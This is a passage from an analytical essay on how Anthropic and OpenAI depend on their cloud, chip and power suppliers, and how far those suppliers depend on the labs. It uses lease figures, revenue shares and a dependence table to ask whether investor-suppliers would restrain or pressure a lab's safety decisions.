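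Anthropic still owns very little of this. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The programme therefore replaces one group of suppliers with another, made up of landlords, power companies and chip lessors. Most of these new suppliers don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than Google or Amazon to want anything from Anthropic besides rent.

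The new suppliers want long rental commitments. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom last five years, but some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20, with payments that rise every year. It has also agreed to pay fuel costs at some sites, with no upper limit. A developer needs such commitments to borrow the money for a power station. Anthropic would find it hard to shrink while bound by them, even though it could in theory change its chip supplier three times during one 20-year power contract.

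Anthropic also still depends on its cloud suppliers to some extent. According to the prospectus, some cloud providers and chip partners had supported part of the construction with money or credit. If a lender approved a project only because a hyperscaler guaranteed the payments, Anthropic would need that hyperscaler's goodwill for the next project too.

OpenAI is also designing its own chips with Broadcom, which would put it in a better position to respond if NVIDIA raised prices. But it would still need a manufacturer, which for such advanced chips almost always means TSMC, and its engineers would have to support yet another kind of chip.

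### Sales through the clouds

Anthropic has diversified its sales less than its compute. Cloud marketplaces, where the hyperscalers' business customers can buy Claude, brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That share rose steeply after 2023 but has levelled off, and was down from 48 percent in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes.

The marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue fell slightly, but far more money came through them because the company grew so quickly. Its revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, including about $14.6 billion from marketplace sales.

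If a hyperscaler stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would keep some of the customers who had bought it there. Suppose sales through one cloud bring in 20 percent of a lab's revenue, and customers accounting for half of those sales would move to the lab's own service or to another cloud. The lab would then lose 10 percent of its revenue. But customers have reasons to stay with their cloud company. Many have promised to spend a certain amount with it and can count marketplace purchases towards that amount, and a new vendor may need approval from their lawyers and security staff.

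The cloud company would also lose its fee on those sales, and a customer who particularly wanted Claude might move other work to a competing cloud. Because all three hyperscalers offer Claude, none can keep it off the market, and each has a reason not to be the only one without it.

The larger concern is that a lab depends on the same companies for both compute and sales. A serious dispute with Amazon could threaten Anthropic's Trainium capacity, part of its sales and up to $15 billion of further investment at once. An index for any one of these would understate how much was at risk. With the same scores, Anthropic would be much less dependent if it bought compute from one set of companies and sold Claude through another.

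### How much the suppliers depend on the labs

Casciaro and Piskorski distinguish mutual dependence from an imbalance of power, which requires measuring how much each party depends on the other. The table below compares the yearly cost of Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts with the supplier revenue figures from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Share of the four contracts' yearly cost | Contract's yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
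|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 52% | 63% (SpaceX) |
| Google | 23% | 4.1% (Alphabet) |
| Amazon | 15% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 9% | 2.1% |

By this rough measure, Anthropic depends on each hyperscaler more than the hyperscaler depends on it. Anthropic and SpaceX are closer to being mutually dependent. Some smaller suppliers also depend heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with Akamai is worth about 39 percent of Akamai's yearly revenue, and its contract with Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's yearly revenue.

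Other measures make Amazon look far more dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum commitment is about 19 percent of all the future business that customers have promised to Amazon's cloud, by Sean's calculation. Amazon values its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion, equal to about a third of its 2025 revenue. This compares a stock of wealth with a year of sales, so it only gives a sense of scale. Still, it suggests that Amazon's managers have more reason to think about Anthropic's share price than about what Anthropic pays for cloud computing.

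OpenAI matters more to Microsoft as a customer. It brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 and another $10 billion in the following quarter. That pace would bring $40 billion a year, two-thirds more than the year before, even though OpenAI had been free to buy elsewhere since October 2025. Oracle may be the most exposed of OpenAI's large suppliers. If its $300 billion contract with OpenAI lasts about five years, as the press reported when the companies signed it, the payments would average $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year.

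#### Why a share of revenue can mislead

A supplier depends on a customer only to the extent that the customer would be hard to replace. Suppose SpaceX lost the $37 billion a year it gets from Anthropic. If chips were scarce and it could rent the same ones to others for 80 percent of the price, it would lose about $7 billion a year, which would be painful but bearable. If there were a glut and it could get only 40 percent, it would lose about $22 billion. The 63 percent in the table therefore greatly overstates how much SpaceX needs Anthropic during a shortage.

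Amazon's Trainium chips are harder to rent to someone else, because few companies have software that runs well on them. SemiAnalysis described Anthropic as the "anchor customer" for well over a gigawatt of capacity that Amazon was finishing. A supplier that builds so much for one customer gives that customer leverage to demand better terms. But OpenAI has since promised to use about two gigawatts of Trainium. Once OpenAI has adapted its software, it could take over chips Anthropic no longer wanted. This will weaken Anthropic's bargaining position, even though none of Anthropic's own contracts will have changed.

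#### Restraint or a reason to intervene

A supplier with a large stake in a lab, or a lot of revenue at risk, has reason to avoid demands that would hurt the lab's business. But many of the decisions that independence is meant to protect, such as delaying a model or refusing a customer, also hurt that business. Suppose Anthropic considers delaying a model for safety reasons, and the delay would reduce Anthropic's value by 2 percent. Amazon would lose about $4.8 billion on its holding. A cloud company with the same minimum commitment and no shares would lose almost nothing and might not even ask about the delay. So mutual dependence could make Amazon less likely to make harmful demands as a supplier, but more worried as an investor about decisions that lower Anthropic's value.

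Microsoft's actions in November 2023 fit this account. It had built its products around OpenAI's models, and when OpenAI's board put those products at risk by dismissing Sam Altman, Microsoft responded within days by offering to hire the whole staff. A supplier that could easily have bought models elsewhere would have had less reason to get involved. In April 2026, when OpenAI wanted to sell more through other clouds, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and stood to profit from the extra sales. Its dependence on OpenAI pushed it to do whatever made OpenAI more valuable, first by working against the board's decision and later by giving the company more freedom.

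Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence of restraint by its suppliers. Refusing the Pentagon's terms put Anthropic's value at risk, but Amazon and Google invested more while the dispute continued. They may have judged that giving way would do more harm to Anthropic, through its reputation and staff, than losing one customer would, in which case their financial interest happened to match Anthropic's principles. A harder test would be a decision that clearly made a lab less valuable for years. Neither lab has yet made one while its suppliers had this much money at stake.
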